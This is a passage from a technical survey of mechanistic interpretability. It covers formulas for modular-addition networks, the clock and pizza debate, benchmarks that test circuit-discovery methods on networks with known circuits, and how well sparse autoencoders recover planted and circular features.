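For a network of squaring neurons, we can calculate how far the trained network can differ from the idealised one by bounding the effect of the remainder. Running the idealised network does not give this bound. Suppose that every weight is within δ of its value in the formula. A neuron's contribution to a logit is its output weight times the square of the sum of its two input weights. In the formula, the output weight is at most 1 in size and the sum is at most 2. The errors can raise these to 1 + δ and 2 + 2δ, so each neuron's contribution changes by at most 4(1 + δ)³ − 4.

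The solution with six neurons per frequency has 3(p − 1) neurons and a margin of 3p/2. The correct answer keeps the largest logit if every logit changes by less than half the margin. For every odd p, this holds when each weight is within δ = 0.02 of the formula, so checking the weights is enough to show that the network is correct on every input pair, without running it.

This is the strongest of the checks because it covers every weight and every input, including any systematic pattern in the remainder. It is also the hardest to pass, because the calculation assumes that all the errors add up in the same direction, whereas in practice many cancel. A trained network could have errors much larger than 0.02 and still make no mistakes. Yip and colleagues had the same problem when they treated the ReLU layer as an approximate calculation of an integral. They could prove only that its relative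 error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, but the actual error was between 3% and 5%. Failing to prove a tight limit is therefore weak evidence against a formula.

### The formula inside a larger transformer

In a bigger network, modular addition may be only one step, so a researcher first has to find the part that does it. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?, with addition modulo 59. The network has to look up b before adding 19. Attention finds the two numbers and brings them together, and a layer of 512 hidden neurons adds them.

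To isolate the addition module, Exoo and colleagues skipped the look-up and gave the hidden layer the two numbers directly, in the form the second attention layer would pass them on. The module added all but two of the 3,481 possible pairs correctly (99.94%). They also compared the hidden layer's inputs for questions that asked for the same sum in variables and in plain numbers. The inputs were very similar, so the network appears to use the same module for both.

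Exoo and colleagues used the formula as a template and compared it with the input to one hidden neuron. The score of 99.94% is evidence about where the addition happens, but it doesn't show that the weights follow Gromov's formula, because the isolated module still had its learned weights. Replacing those weights with ideal waves, or reporting the fit for all 512 neurons, would have tested the formula.

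Exoo and colleagues also used the formula in a theorem about training. They assumed an addition module with a complex-number version of Gromov's weights, which produces the same flawed indicator as a network with a shared lookup table. In a simplified model, they proved that the first training step then pushes the attention weights mainly towards finding the value assigned to the right variable.

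Their analysis of the mechanism covers a single training run. They expected other runs to give the same result, and a second run showed similar jumps in accuracy, although at different times. Weight measurements for more runs would be useful, because only about half of Yip and colleagues' networks passed the strict versions of both checks.

### Do clock and pizza networks share one account?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues based their case for a single algorithm partly on a formula for the first layer. They assumed that each neuron receives the sum of two cosines, as in Gromov's solution, and proved that the relation between the phases α and β determines the shape of everything a frequency group receives.

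If α and β are equal in every neuron, two coordinates are enough to describe the group's input, and the possible inputs form a disc, the shape associated with the pizza. If the phases are independent, four coordinates are needed, and the inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc. The circle that the clock description requires at this stage can't arise under these assumptions. So the disc and the torus correspond to two versions of the same formula, one with a shared lookup table and one with separate tables.

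To see which version networks learn, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. If α = β, that pair has n = m. For most neurons, the pair was on or near the line n = m in both the constant-attention networks, which were supposed to be pizzas, and the learned-attention networks, which were supposed to be clocks. On a statistical measure of the distance between distributions, these two types were 0.034 apart, while they were 0.20 and 0.17 away from networks that keep the two inputs separate. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also reports that, after the numbers are reordered so that each neuron's wave completes one cycle, pizza neurons look almost identical to ones that follow the simple two-cosine formula.

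The match is not perfect. The difference between the clock and pizza types was small but statistically significant. It was much larger on gradient symmetricity, a measure Zhong and colleagues had introduced to tell the two algorithms apart, which compares how a logit responds to small changes in each input. On this measure, the distance between the two types was 0.775, while their distances from the networks with separate inputs were 1.35 and 1.24. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention networks contained an extra wave in n + m, because attention had already done a little of the multiplication that the clock description requires.

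One formula therefore covers most of the first layer in both types, and the evidence for two entirely separate algorithms is weak. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the part the formula doesn't cover. The same weights can look like either algorithm, depending on which terms a researcher includes. In the transformer that Yip and colleagues studied, the clock formula fitted the full logits better. But when they counted only the part of the logits that comes from the |x| half of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

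## Known circuits as a test of circuit-discovery methods

In the clock and pizza dispute, researchers disagreed about what the neurons of a small network compute. In a language model, they first have to find the circuit, the set of parts responsible for a given behaviour. Several programs search for circuits automatically, and the most direct way to check one is to run it on a network whose circuit is already known.

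### How the search works

A circuit-discovery program treats a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, and layers of hidden neurons. An edge connects two nodes if the later one uses the earlier one's output as input.

The researcher supplies a task as paired prompts. A common task is indirect object identification, in which "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end with "Mary", and a second prompt with different names should end differently. Researchers usually measure behaviour as the logit of the first prompt's answer minus the logit of the second's.

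To score an edge, the program runs the network on the first prompt but replaces what that edge carries with its value from the second prompt. The score is the resulting change in the measure. This takes one run per edge, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once:

score = (x′ − x) · ∂L/∂x

Here x and x′ are the activations that the edge carries on the two prompts, and L is the measure of behaviour. The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with the activation. EAP-IG, a variant, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts to allow for curvature. ACDC removes edges one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output more than slightly. Subnetwork probing uses training to learn which parts it can switch off.

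The program then keeps the most important edges, and researchers measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is the fraction of the behaviour that remains when they patch everything else. A faithful circuit can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network, but the intact network may produce it in another way. The measured faithfulness also depends on what replaces the patched parts. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that changing the replacement alone can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

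### Networks built around a known circuit

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that acts on each position separately becomes a layer of hidden neurons, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. The compiler represents the program as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and replaces each operation with a ready-made block of weights. It then assigns the blocks to layers and gives each variable its own directions in the activations that the layers share.

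One example program calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". In the compiled network, a hidden layer marks each x and an attention head averages the marks. The network carries 14 numbers at each position; 12 encode the input, and the other two hold the mark and the running fraction. Two of the network's four layers do nothing. Tracr provides constructed solutions for many tasks, although some of its blocks only approximate the functions they are meant to compute.

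The main complaint about compiled networks is that they don't resemble trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own directions, whereas trained networks may represent several features in overlapping directions. A discovery method could do well on compiled networks just by finding the parts that aren't zero. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged that the models are not necessarily realistic, and used training to compress the activations into fewer dimensions. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that components that were entirely zero before compression are still zero afterwards.

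Gupta and colleagues kept the compiled circuits but trained new weights for them. They matched each component of a compiled network with a component of a larger, untrained one, then trained the larger network to meet three conditions. It had to give the right answers, patching a matched component had to have the same effect on the output in both networks, and patching an unmatched component had to have no effect. Without the last condition, unmatched components took over part of the computation. They trained the main networks until these met both patching conditions on all the validation data. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. In the example they plotted, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

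These more realistic weights make it less certain that a network uses the intended circuit. Nobody has a formula for them, so the evidence comes from patching tests like those used to train the network. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of patching them, components outside the circuit also affected the output. They accept that the intended circuits may therefore not fully match the ones the networks use, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

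### How well the methods recover known circuits

The usual score for a discovery method on these networks is the AUROC, which is roughly the chance that the method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On 16 networks, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, although earlier tests on hand-found circuits had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

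EAP may have done poorly partly because of how the networks were trained. EAP relies on gradients, and these networks had very small ones, possibly because training continued until they met the patching conditions perfectly. Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on these small networks won't give faithful results on large ones. But that inference is weak if the special training can itself cause a method to fail.

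*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes one network trained to use a known circuit for indirect object identification. The best method was a version of EAP-IG, with an AUROC of 0.81. Plain EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78, and random scores gave 0.44. Exact patching of each edge, which EAP approximates, scored only 0.28, meaning that it tended to rank edges outside the circuit above those inside it. On GPT-2 small, a language model without a known circuit, exact patching gave one of the closest matches to the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and also that scores for single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together. One network is too few to settle the ranking, but the problem with exact patching was visible only because the circuit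 was known.

A high AUROC can also hide many mistakes, because most edges lie outside the circuit and are easy to reject. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reran the established methods on 16 networks with known circuits, where the median circuit contained 5.7% of the edges. EAP-IG's median AUROC, which takes every possible cut-off into account, was 0.975. But when limited to as many edges as the true circuit has, EAP-IG found a median of only 58% of the true edges, and no method exceeded 59%. Edge-level subnetwork probing was second-best at preserving behaviour but found 47%.

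Known circuits can also serve as training data. Tan and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise circuit edges from 25 labelled examples. On 16 new cases, it reached a median AUROC of 0.946 but recovered fewer edges than ACDC or EAP-IG within the same size limit.

### A circuit found by hand

For language models, the usual reference is a circuit that researchers traced by hand. Wang and colleagues found the best-known one, for indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small. Its final stage consists of "Name Mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. "S-Inhibition" heads steer the Name Mover heads away from the repeated name.

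Seth and colleagues used their software library, CircuitKIT, to test six methods against this circuit. They compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the circuit found by hand.

| Method | Behaviour recovered, rest patched | Behaviour recovered, rest set to zero | Reference heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 100% | 88% | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 100% | 22% | 67% |
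| CD-T | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| IBCircuit | 49% | 71% | 33% |
| ACDC | 21% | 4% | 13% |

The three EAP methods recovered the behaviour perfectly under patching but missed a third or more of the reference heads. CD-T, which tracks how much each component contributes during an ordinary run, found none of the reference heads, but its circuit was highly faithful on both measures. Twelve of its 15 components were layers of hidden neurons, which could not count as correct because the reference list contains only heads. ACDC scored low partly because the test converted its variable-sized set of edges into a fixed number of components.

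These results can't show whether CD-T found a real alternative or the reference is incomplete. Wang and colleagues identified their heads through patching experiments, so the reference shares some of the weaknesses of the methods it is used to test. In a compiled network, a method that misses a component has definitely made an error.

### Exact importance scores that mislead

The formula for the twelve-neuron network that adds modulo 5 gives the exact effect of every edit, which knowing the circuit alone does not. On the input 0 + 0, for example, removing one of the six frequency-1 neurons can do more damage than removing all six.

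The table shows how the margin on this input, normally 7.5, changes when we edit each of the six neurons separately. Besides deletion, it includes mean ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to its average over all 25 inputs, which is 1 for every neuron.

| Neuron t | Activation on 0 + 0 | Margin after deletion | Margin after mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.26 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.50 | 7.02 |
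| 2 | 1 | 7.02 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.50 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 7.02 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.50 | 7.02 |

Apart from neuron 0, deletion identifies only neurons 2 and 4 as important, while mean ablation identifies only 1, 3 and 5. Both sets of results are exact, but they measure the effects of different changes. Neurons 1, 3 and 5 are inactive on this input, so deleting them changes nothing. Neurons 2 and 4 are already at their average, so mean ablation leaves them unchanged. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a similar conflict in pre-trained language models, where zeroing neurons and replacing their activations with values from other inputs gave completely different results for the same neurons. The cause of such a conflict is much harder to identify without a formula.

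The scores aren't additive either. Deleting the neurons one at a time lowers the margin by a total of 8.19, but deleting them together lowers it by only 5.43. The correct answer's lead over one wrong answer, 2, shows why. Deleting neuron 0 reduces this lead by 7.24, while deleting neuron 2 increases it by 1.41 and deleting neuron 4 increases it by 0.40, for a net reduction of 5.43. The margin doesn't reflect these increases because, after deleting either neuron 2 or neuron 4, a different wrong answer becomes the closest rival.

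Averaging over all inputs can also give every neuron the same score. Suppose we score each neuron by how much deleting it lowers the correct logit relative to the average wrong one. Averaged over the 25 inputs, the drop is exactly 0.625 for all twelve neurons, so a program that keeps the six highest-scoring neurons has to choose arbitrarily.

The network's accuracy depends on which six neurons the program keeps. The six neurons of either frequency get every answer right. So do the even-numbered neurons of both frequencies, which together are the six-neuron network with a shared lookup table. In each odd-numbered neuron, the two lookup tables are exact opposites, so if the program keeps only those six, they all stay inactive whenever the inputs are equal, and the network gives all five answers the same score on those pairs.

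Individual scores therefore can't identify a good set of neurons here, but the formula can, because it specifies which unwanted waves each neuron adds and which other neurons cancel them.

### More than one correct circuit

The twelve-neuron network also shows that a known mechanism can have more than one circuit. Its two frequency groups share no neurons, yet either group alone gets all 25 answers right. Even the three even-numbered neurons of one frequency are enough to get every answer right, although the margin falls to 0.20 on some inputs.

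Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

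Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't yield a single interpretation. With two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the neurons so that interventions on the algorithm and the network always agreed, and each algorithm had at least one such match. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

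These counts partly reflect a lenient standard. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, and a circuit qualified if it gave the right answers, however narrowly. In the twelve-neuron network, the number of correct circuits depends on what we require:

- If a circuit only has to give the right answers, many sets of neurons qualify.
- If all the unwanted waves within a frequency have to cancel, only the complete group of six qualifies.
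- If the logits have to match exactly, only the whole network qualifies, because every neuron adds ½ to the correct answer through the wanted wave.

A stricter standard can thus make the answer unique, but the strictest one doesn't simplify the network. Proving that a circuit matches the full network over a whole range of inputs is also a stricter test, but other circuits might still pass it. Méloux and colleagues question whether uniqueness is needed, since an explanation may be useful if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. That is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the model will do when the part outside the chosen circuit determines its output.

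The same issue affects benchmark scores. A compiled or specially trained network has one official circuit, and any other edges a method finds count as errors even if they preserve the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues limited this problem by training components outside the circuit to have no effect, but a low score may still reflect both real mistakes and valid alternatives.

### Different circuits in language models

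*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for a language model that has two faithful circuits with little overlap. The two frequency groups in the twelve-neuron network are an extreme case, with no overlap. Low overlap alone does not establish whether two circuits represent different mechanisms.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model must continue with D. They ran ACDC repeatedly on five language models, using rare words in some runs and common ones in others, and obtained 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but this may not mean that the models process the words differently. Edges found with only one type of word also helped with the other type, and repeating the search with words of the same frequency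 also produced different circuits. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished them. Their conclusion fits the two frequency groups, which use the same formula with different values of k. It fits the XOR networks less well, because their competing interpretations involve different logic gates.

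The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not just the edges the search chose. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well on the MIB benchmark.

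Comparisons between circuits need similar care. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from ordinary networks with circuits from networks in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. The circuits shared few connections but seemed to share many attention heads. Much of that agreement came from a fixed rule for choosing among heads with equal scores, and it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. In the twelve-neuron network, where all the average scores are tied, a fixed rule would select the same six neurons every time and make an arbitrary choice look like a stable finding.

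### What patching one part at a time can miss

Patching one input at a time can miss the operation that a network performs. Suppose the twelve-neuron network receives 0 + 0, and we measure its score for the answer 2. If we patch in the value for 1 in place of the first 0, the network calculates 1 + 0 and the score stays at −1.5. It also stays at −1.5 if we patch only the second 0. If we patch both, the network calculates 1 + 1 and the score rises by 7.5, to 6.

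The cause is the product 2uv in (u + v)². If patching changes u by d₁ and v by d₂, the joint effect on the neuron's activation differs from the sum of the separate effects by 2d₁d₂. Tan and colleagues derive a more general version for two edges that enter the same component. There, the size of the interaction depends on the curvature of the network's response. EAP leaves this interaction out. EAP-IG can include some of it, but it divides the effect among individual edges without showing which pairs interact.

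Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how many interactions patching one component at a time can miss. They considered explanations that are polynomials of degree three or less, for components that influence one another linearly. Single patches cannot test 30% of the dimensions in this space of explanations when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. In 185 runs on three real language models, such interactions were never completely invisible to single patches. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction they had predicted was more than ten times as visible when they patched both components together.

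Kadu and colleagues also tested whether changing an S-Inhibition head in the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification altered the effect of a Name Mover head whose output they controlled. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, and a repeat with 24 new prompts also met their criteria for a small change. For this pair of heads, a score from patching one head at a time is therefore a good guide to what happens when both change. They call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads did not settle whether this stability is specific to the circuit.

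## Known features as a test of dictionary methods

Circuit-discovery programs start from a network's existing parts, such as attention heads and neurons. In trained networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also use dictionary methods, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of learned directions, called features, in the hope that each has a single meaning. Nobody has a list of the right features for a language model, so it is hard to check whether the learned ones are those the network uses.

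### How dictionary methods work

The most common dictionary method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of another. For an activation vector x, its encoder calculates a list of strengths z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then adds up learned directions d_j in those proportions:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = c + Σ_j z_j d_j

Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions, which all have length 1, to minimise

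|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_j z_j

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises using many directions at once. SAEs usually have many more directions than x has dimensions, to allow for features whose directions overlap.

Several variants enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths for each input, BatchTopK applies that limit on average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction. Matryoshka SAEs also have to reconstruct the activations using only the first part of their dictionary. A sparse crosscoder calculates one list of strengths from several layers, and each feature has a separate direction in each layer.

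A dictionary can reproduce all the variation in a network's activations and still contain the wrong features. Researchers often judge dictionaries by the share of variation they reproduce, called explained variance. Suppose a network stores two features as perpendicular directions A and B, each with strength 1 when present, and B never appears without A. A dictionary containing A and B reconstructs every activation, and so does one containing A and the direction halfway between A and B. When both features are present, the second dictionary uses one direction with strength 1.41 instead of two with a total strength of 2, so it scores better on the training objective.

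### Features planted in synthetic data

Researchers can measure recovery directly by generating artificial activations from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation combined about 20 of these features, and at first every feature was equally likely to appear. The team trained four sparse autoencoder (SAE) variants, giving each the correct number of directions and the correct average number active.

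BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction). TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active features for every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

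They then made some features far more common than others, as in real language models. TopK's recovery fell to 43%. The other three variants recovered 7% to 9%, and almost all the features they found were among the most common. Across the two settings, these three explained 67% to 73% of the variance. The data contained no noise, so the true features at the right strengths would have explained all of it. The shortfall is a warning sign here, but a researcher studying a language model doesn't know how much variance the right dictionary would explain.

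*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to appear together, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 is high only if a direction is active when its feature is present and inactive otherwise. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information.

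A variant called Matching Pursuit, which picks directions one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered the known features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell, because it used accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

The SAEs in this benchmark had only 4,096 directions, so they could not represent every feature separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size on the grounds that SAEs for language models are also too small. The imperfect scores therefore reflect limited capacity as well as flaws in the methods.

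In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained basic SAEs with 256 or 512 directions, varying the sparsity penalty and the share of features arranged in pairs like A and B above. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own learned direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all 256 features, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. In the best of the ten settings, the SAEs recovered an average of 3.6% of the features. Capacity can't explain these results, because every SAE had at least as many directions as there were features.

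None of the 200 SAEs merged two features into one direction by Plascencia's definition either, although theory predicts merging for an ideal dictionary with just two such features. Doubling the training time in one setting barely changed the result. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced no full recovery, but 1,100 of them had only 128 directions and could not have succeeded.

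The learned codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, with about 75 to 123 directions active at a time in a 64-dimensional space. Because 64 independent directions are enough to build any vector, near-perfect reconstruction was almost guaranteed and is little evidence that the directions were right. The result is strong evidence about basic SAEs this dense, and weaker evidence about variants such as TopK that limit the number of active directions.

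### Which benchmark scores track true quality

For language models, researchers rely on indirect scores, such as how well a few SAE features predict a concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on Gemma-2-2B by fixing parts of the SAE at random values. The partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on automated ratings of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on making targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, each direction could move up to 37° from its random starting point. That leaves considerable room for learning, so this version's scores don't show that random directions are as good as trained ones.

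In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the known features of SynthSAEBench to check SAE benchmark scores. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and compared their scores on synthetic versions of three standard tests with how closely their directions matched the true feature directions.

Sparse probing, which detects concepts from a few SAE features, tracked true quality fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts involving features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. But nearly every SAE scored above 99% on the easiest version, even those with much lower average similarity to the true features, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the SAEs.

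The other two tests measure what happens after deleting the SAE features most associated with a concept. Targeted Probe Perturbation had essentially no correlation with true quality at its standard setting. Spurious Correlation Removal had a correlation of 0.65 at its standard setting of ten deleted features, but −0.64 with 500. Because the true features were known, they could also be used to build a perfect dictionary, which Spurious Correlation Removal ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even at the standard setting.

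### What a dictionary should do with a circle

In all of these benchmarks, the features exist only in the data. No network computes them and no later layer uses them, so the tests can't show whether a dictionary has captured what matters to a computation. Each planted feature is also a single direction. In a modular addition network, the weights compute the features, later layers use them, and the features come in pairs.

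*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) describes how frequency k places each number n at the point (cos(2πkn/p), sin(2πkn/p)) on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Consistent with this, Rangamani found that the number of independent directions in the weights of recurrent networks was always twice the number of significant frequencies.

Neither direction in the pair has a meaning of its own, since any two perpendicular directions in the same plane describe the circle equally well. A fair test therefore has to compare planes. If a dictionary's axes are turned by 45° from the sine and cosine, each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with them and fails the thresholds used above, even though the dictionary spans the right plane.

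An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so a circle centred on zero takes four directions: cosine, sine and their negatives. (Two are enough if the constant c shifts the centre, but then both are active almost all the time.) The SAE could also give each of the p points its own direction, with a threshold high enough to exclude neighbouring points. Both dictionaries reconstruct the circle perfectly. For p = 113, they compare as follows.

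| | Cosine, sine and their negatives | One direction per point |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | 4 | 113 |
| Usually active at once | 2 | 1 |
| Average total strength | 1.27 | 1 |
| Variance explained by any four directions | 100% | 3.5% |
| Share of a direction's variation at its strongest frequency | 84% | 1.8% |

The sparsity penalty depends on total strength, so it favours splitting the circle into points, and more strongly when a layer contains several circles. With five circles of equal size, the circle dictionary has an average total strength of 6.37. A dictionary with one direction for each number, covering all five circles at once, has a total strength of √5, or about 2.24. Its features would be easy to interpret ("this is 7") and its reconstruction would be perfect, but the dictionary would only repeat the network's input and reveal nothing about the waves the network uses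 to add.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this preference in practice. When they trained ReLU SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs divided the circle among dozens of directions. They warn that a large SAE could use most of its capacity on common shapes such as circles and miss rarer features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

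The splitting stopped early when the distance from the centre varied, probably because a threshold that isolates one point at a given distance is also exceeded by its neighbours at a greater distance. If so, the formula for modular addition predicts where splitting should occur. Each number's own circle has a fixed radius, so SAEs should tend to split it. With a shared lookup table, the hidden layer receives the sum of two points on the circle. The sum's distance from the centre varies with n − m, so splitting should be less advantageous there.

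### Telling recovery from splitting

The last two rows of the table suggest two tests. The first measures how much of the circle a few directions can reconstruct. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, applied this test to synthetic mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes. The SAE recovered the shapes best when it used about four directions per input. It broke them into pieces when it used fewer, and spread them over many redundant directions when it used more. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where days of the week and colours also form curved shapes, SAEs needed far more directions than the shapes had dimensions.

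The other test requires the formula. It applies a Fourier transform to a direction's strength as a function of n. A correctly recovered direction is half of a wave and has 84% of its variation at one frequency, while a direction for a single point has its variation spread equally over all 56 frequencies.

Bhalla and colleagues also looked at which directions are active together, since directions that jointly describe a shape should tend to appear together and directions for separate pieces should exclude one another. This worked better than comparing the directions themselves, but it could mislead in modular addition, where cosine and its negative are never active together, even in a correct dictionary, and every frequency is present on every input. The constant presence of every frequency also breaks the assumption behind SAEs that only a few features are present at a time, so failure on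 modular addition would be weaker evidence about sparse features.

Deleting directions would show more about how the network uses them. Deleting one number's direction should ruin the answers for that number and leave the others unchanged. Deleting the four directions for a circle should remove one frequency from every answer, which usually narrows the margin without causing mistakes. In related work on Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the model seems to use the curve's shape. But there is no formula for exactly how the output should have changed.

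### An earlier attempt: the Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to design a method that accounts for how the network uses its features. They began with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They dropped directions with almost no variation and rescaled the rest to vary equally. They then calculated how strongly small changes in each direction affect the next layer, rotated the axes to line up with the strongest effects, and dropped directions with no effect. Unlike SAEs, this method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

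They tested the new method on five transformers trained to add modulo 113, expecting up to two features per frequency. It removed irrelevant directions better than PCA did. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 irrelevant features across the five networks with PCA and three with the new method. But the new method wasn't clearly better at separating frequencies. It gave each network between 13 and 18 features, among the leading 30, that had over 90% of their variation in a single wave. PCA gave the same range in four networks and only five such features in the other. The new method needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the hidden layer in only three.

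The formula suggests why frequencies are hard to separate. PCA distinguishes directions only by how much the data varies along them, so it can mix two circles of the same size. The rescaling step removes any difference in size, so only the frequencies' effects on the next layer can then separate them. Two frequencies with equally strong effects may stay mixed. Mixing different frequencies hides the algorithm, though mixing the sine and cosine of one frequency is harmless.

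On the language models GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, the features were no easier to interpret than those from PCA. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method was not applicable to large language models in its current form.

### Interactions between crosscoder features

If a crosscoder's features explained a network completely, one could follow each feature through the layers separately and add up the results. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how far this fails. The measure comes from an attempt to write a compact proof, which guarantees a level of performance with less computation than running the network on every input.

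Let ε_l be a limit on the crosscoder's reconstruction error at layer l, x̂_l its reconstruction there, and f_l the function that the layer computes. Then

ε_l = K_l · ε_(l−1) + |f_l(x̂_(l−1)) − x̂_l|

where K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The first term is the error carried over from the previous layer. The second is the new error, found by running the previous reconstruction through the real layer and comparing the result with the crosscoder's reconstruction of that layer.

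Part of the new error arises because several features feed the same neuron. The proof keeps only the largest contribution to each neuron, from what the study calls the dominant feature, and treats the rest as error. ReLU never magnifies a difference, so the error in the neuron's output is at most the total size of the contributions left out. If feature j contributes s_j to a neuron where feature i is dominant, their interaction is

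I(i, j) = |w| · |s_j| / N

where |w| is the length of the neuron's output weights and N adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer. This is an upper limit on the effect. Two positive contributions to an active neuron simply add up, for example, but they still count as an interaction.

The study trained crosscoders with 1,536 features on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. On average, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's input, measured by the total size of the contributions. Adding a penalty on the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase. The trade-off was similar for Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion weights.

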